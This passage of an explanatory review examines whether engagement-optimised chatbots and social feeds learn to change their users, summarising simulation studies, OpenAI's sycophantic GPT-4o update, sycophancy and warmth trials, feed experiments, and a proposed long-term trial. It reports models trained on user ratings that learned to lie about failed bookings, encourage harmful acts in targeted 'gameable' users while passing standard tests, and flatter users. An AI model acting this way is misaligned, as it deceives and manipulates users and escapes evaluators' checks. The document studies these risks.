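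The same limit applies to *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment* (Adorno, Moharir and Kandala, 2026), which simulated a lonely user. Programs trained for engagement learned to provide immediate relief without improving the user's underlying state, but the simulation assumes that repeated comfort does harm. More hopeful simulations have this weakness too. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) combined a module that maximises engagement with one that discourages very long sessions. Its simulated users showed less addiction-like behaviour, with no loss of engagement.

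### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

Language models make the learning question more pressing, because companies can train them on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tried this with a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and simulated users. They generated about 128,000 opening situations, in which users wanted emotional support, help with a booking, advice about a risky choice or answers to political questions. After each round of conversations, they retrained the model on the ratings.

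The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in almost all of these situations. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users to take drugs or steal if they had said they wanted to, and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour.

In the emotional-support conversations, Williams and colleagues also tried making only 2% of users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from hints in their background and encouraged only them. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but in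 the booking conversations, the chatbot trained this way stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of booking at all.

Much of this is gaming that doesn't change anyone. The emotional-support conversations contained a single reply, so the chatbot got high ratings by finding people who already wanted the wrong kind of encouragement. The conversations about risky choices come closer to Bob's case. In these, a user who was unsure about something like trying smoking made a decision and then kept rating the chatbot. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks because users who took the harmful step rated it higher afterwards. Williams and colleagues had specified that these users would enjoy the experience, and they call this set-up unrealistic.

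They also tried planning over as many as ten steps, which the theory of influence incentives suggests should be more dangerous. This did not produce significantly more harm than planning over one or two steps, apparently because the training became unstable. They expect better training methods to fix the instability.

Williams and colleagues had no real users, but they cite a study from the same year that tested real people. In it, Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can teach a model to convince evaluators that its wrong answers to factual and coding questions are right. The trained model influenced people's judgement, but only about particular answers during a rating task.

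### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI ran something like the first half of this experiment by accident when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree and please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

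The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this signal, together with changes to memory and other features, weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't blame any one change. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

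The warning signs before release were weak. The model did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model anyway. Approval had risen, as expected from the new signal, but the model's behaviour had become worse by the company's own standards.

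The episode is the best evidence from a widely used product that rewarding approval can make a chatbot more sycophantic, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o learned to change people. Users can give agreeable answers a thumbs-up without any change in their tastes, so the model could be rewarded without influencing them. Neither statement reports measuring whether users changed, and most users had the update for only a few days.

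### Experiments with flattering assistants

Researchers can test directly how flattery affects people by instructing a model to flatter them. This doesn't show what training would have taught the model, but it lets researchers assign participants at random.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that eleven leading models of the time affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model for eight rounds. On seven-point scales, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the model's answers 9% higher, trusted it more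 and were more willing to use it again.

These effects are large for a single conversation, though the effect on willingness to repair was more than twice as large when people judged an invented conflict. Some of the difference between the groups could also come from the comparison model, which doesn't flatter and may talk people out of their position.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one that neither agreed nor disagreed. In a study of 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict didn't make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that agreement has a smaller effect when compared with neutrality than when compared with pushback. The result doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, who asked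 about different things.

For their main trial, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to no AI. The three AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters in which uncritical support could be harmful, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group's preference for seeking advice from friends and family rather than the AI weakened by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Their satisfaction with their social lives was 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group. Each difference is about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to roughly the 58th percentile.

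The researchers found no significant effect on people's intellectual humility, how understood they felt by other humans, how they rated themselves against the average person, how much time they spent with others, or their mood over the three weeks. Yet when another 500 people tried all three styles, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that its advice was the most useful.

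In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated a strongly sycophantic assistant higher for respect than an objective one (4.47 out of 5, compared with 3.66). They changed their stated opinions in about 37% of discussions, but that figure covers every style of assistant, so it doesn't measure the effect of sycophancy.

### Four weeks with a friendlier AI

The trial that comes closest to measuring induced drift varied a model's warmth instead of its agreement with users. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the model's internal activations to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. They assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings, from cold and formal to very warm, for short conversations every weekday over four weeks.

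People at first rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Their intention to seek AI companionship in future was still 5.8 points higher than that of people who used the colder versions, and they felt sadder when conversations ended. In a separate study, a single conversation had no detectable effect on that intention a month later. So repeated use appears to have changed what people wanted from AI, even as their enjoyment of it faded.

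Warmth had no discernible effect on participants' emotional or social health. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health. This is evidence against the view that a month of friendly AI makes the average person noticeably lonelier or happier. The study covers the general population, though, and can't rule out serious harm to a few vulnerable people.

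The most appealing setting was only moderately warm, and it also produced the most attachment and the strongest wish for future companionship. A company that tuned warmth to maximise users' ratings would therefore end up near the setting that changes people most, whether or not its system had learned to seek that change. Derek's assistant similarly made him unhappy as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

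Observational studies can follow people for longer but can't establish causation. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found no direct association between people's use of AI companions and their later well-being, and indirect associations, through continued use, of only −0.02 to −0.03 in standardised units. These indirect associations might also arise because people who were becoming unhappier for other reasons kept using companions more.

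### Feeds in the field

The largest experiments on real systems have been on social media. In the best-known ones, researchers working with Meta altered the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election. They switched some people to a chronological feed and showed others fewer reshared posts, less from like-minded sources or no political adverts. According to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), none of these changes affected polarisation or various other political attitudes. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, reports the same result for reshared posts.

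This counts strongly against the idea that a feed maintains people's opinions from day to day. But the participants had already used these feeds, possibly for years. If a feed had changed them early on, switching it off for a few months wouldn't necessarily change them back.

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on increased engagement and moved users' opinions in a conservative direction, while switching it off had no comparable effect. One of the researchers told PsyPost that opinions shifted by about 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations. A shift of 0.1 would move an average person to the 54th percentile.

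The researchers found no effect on which party people said they supported. Stray and colleagues also report no change in hostility between the parties. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, attributes the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off to the accounts people followed. The algorithm had promoted conservative posts and political activists, and users kept following such accounts after it was switched off. In the dynamic-reward model, the list of accounts a person follows is part of the state of the world, so the lasting effect may be partly in people's settings and only partly in their minds. The experiment also doesn't show that X's algorithm favoured these posts because they would change users in ways that led to more clicks later.

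Stray and colleagues ran what they describe as a larger and longer test than earlier ones. They recruited 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer. For six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension gave some of them the platforms' usual feeds and the rest one of five alternatives. Some alternatives moved constructive posts up the feed, and another added news from reliable sources.

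On average, the five alternatives reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.03 standard deviations. They narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the narrowing equals about two and a half years of growth, though it is tiny compared with the differences between individuals. The alternatives had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and about 20 seconds a day more on X.

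The experiment shows that changing a feed can change people a little in a direction its designers chose, though it is weaker evidence about feeds that learn from clicks. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) comes closer to testing such feeds, using controlled experiments on human participants. Rankings that rewarded engagement and personalised the results led to more polarised audiences and more extreme reading than neutral rankings did. But the experiments tested engagement and personalisation together, and people can read more extreme articles without adopting more extreme views.

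### What short trials can miss

Sorting the main studies by what they tested shows where the evidence stops:

| Study | Does the objective reward changing people? | Did a system learn to do it? | Did real people change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | Yes, by assumption | Yes | Simulated users only |
| Williams and colleagues | Yes, in some conversations | Yes | Simulated users only |
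| OpenAI's update | It rewards pleasing them | It became more agreeable | No measurement |
| Cheng and colleagues | Ratings reward flattery | No test | Yes, after one conversation |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | People choose flattery | No test | A little, in three weeks |
| Kirk and colleagues | Ratings reward moderate warmth | No test | A little, in four weeks |
| Gauthier and colleagues | No test | No test | A little, in seven weeks |
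| Stray and colleagues | No test | No test | Very little, in six months |

The studies in which a system learned to change people used simulated people, while those with real people tested behaviour that someone other than the system had chosen. The human evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study are a partial exception. The field evidence falls well short of showing that engagement algorithms have already remade people's politics or personalities.

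The trials could still be missing slow drift. At the office model's rates, about 30% of the eventual change would have happened by the end of a seven-week trial if people adapted halfway, and 7% if they adapted almost fully. A measured shift of 0.1 standard deviations could then be part of an eventual shift of 0.33 or 1.5, or it could be the full shift, and one measurement at the end of a trial can't show which.

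Some evidence suggests that the effect of changing a feed doesn't grow steadily. In an earlier experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts down people's feeds and found a 2.1-degree reduction in the gap between the parties after ten days. At that pace, the reduction would exceed 35 degrees in six months, but Stray and colleagues found 1.5 degrees. The comparison is rough, because the two teams changed feeds in different ways and Stray and colleagues couldn't alter what people saw on their phones. Stray and colleagues think their effects had levelled off, since people usually take about three months to respond to a change in a platform.

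Even a longer trial of the same kind would measure only how people respond to a system, not how the system then changes in response to them. Induced drift can build up because the system retrains on people it has already changed, as the office controller does each week. The assistants in these trials followed fixed instructions or settings, and the alternative feeds followed ranking rules chosen in advance. X may retrain its algorithm, but a few thousand participants would hardly affect what it learned.

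### An experiment that could decide it

A company could test all three claims together by randomly assigning users to systems with different objectives for a year or more. Every system would start out identical, and each would serve its own group:

| Group | How its system learns |
|---|---|
| Long-term feedback | Retrains on its own group to maximise engagement over several months |
| Newcomer feedback | Retrains equally often, but only on the first sessions of new users |
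| No retraining | Stays as it was at the start |
| Held out | Uses a plain chronological feed, or an assistant instructed to be neutral |

A system that learns only from newcomers gets no extra reward for changing people over time. If people in the long-term group changed more than those in the newcomer group, their system had probably learned to change them because doing so increased its reward. If the two groups changed equally, and more than the held-out group, the change would be a side effect, and removing the incentive wouldn't prevent it. The company would need to train several copies of each system, because training can find a strategy in one run and miss it in the next.

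The researchers would judge the result by measures that no system had trained on. These could include people's opinions, knowledge and friendships, and the choices they made during a final month when every group used the same system. Surveys every two months would show whether any difference between the groups was still growing. The researchers would also have to check for response shift, and could ask people at the start which changes they would welcome.

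Such a trial would need about 1,600 people in each group at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.03 would take about 17,000 per group, or about 6,000 if people's answers at the start and end had a correlation of 0.8. Keeping that many people until the end would be hard. In Stray and colleagues' study, 17,095 people installed the extension, but the last survey received 3,739 responses.

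The trial would also mean deliberately exposing some people to a system that might learn to manipulate them. For political news or emotional support, that would be hard to justify without close monitoring and a rule for stopping early. A music service could run the trial at much lower risk by asking for volunteers and letting them return to their old recommendations at any time. A result about songs wouldn't settle what happens to political opinions, but it would show whether a system that learns from real people can learn to increase its reward by changing them.
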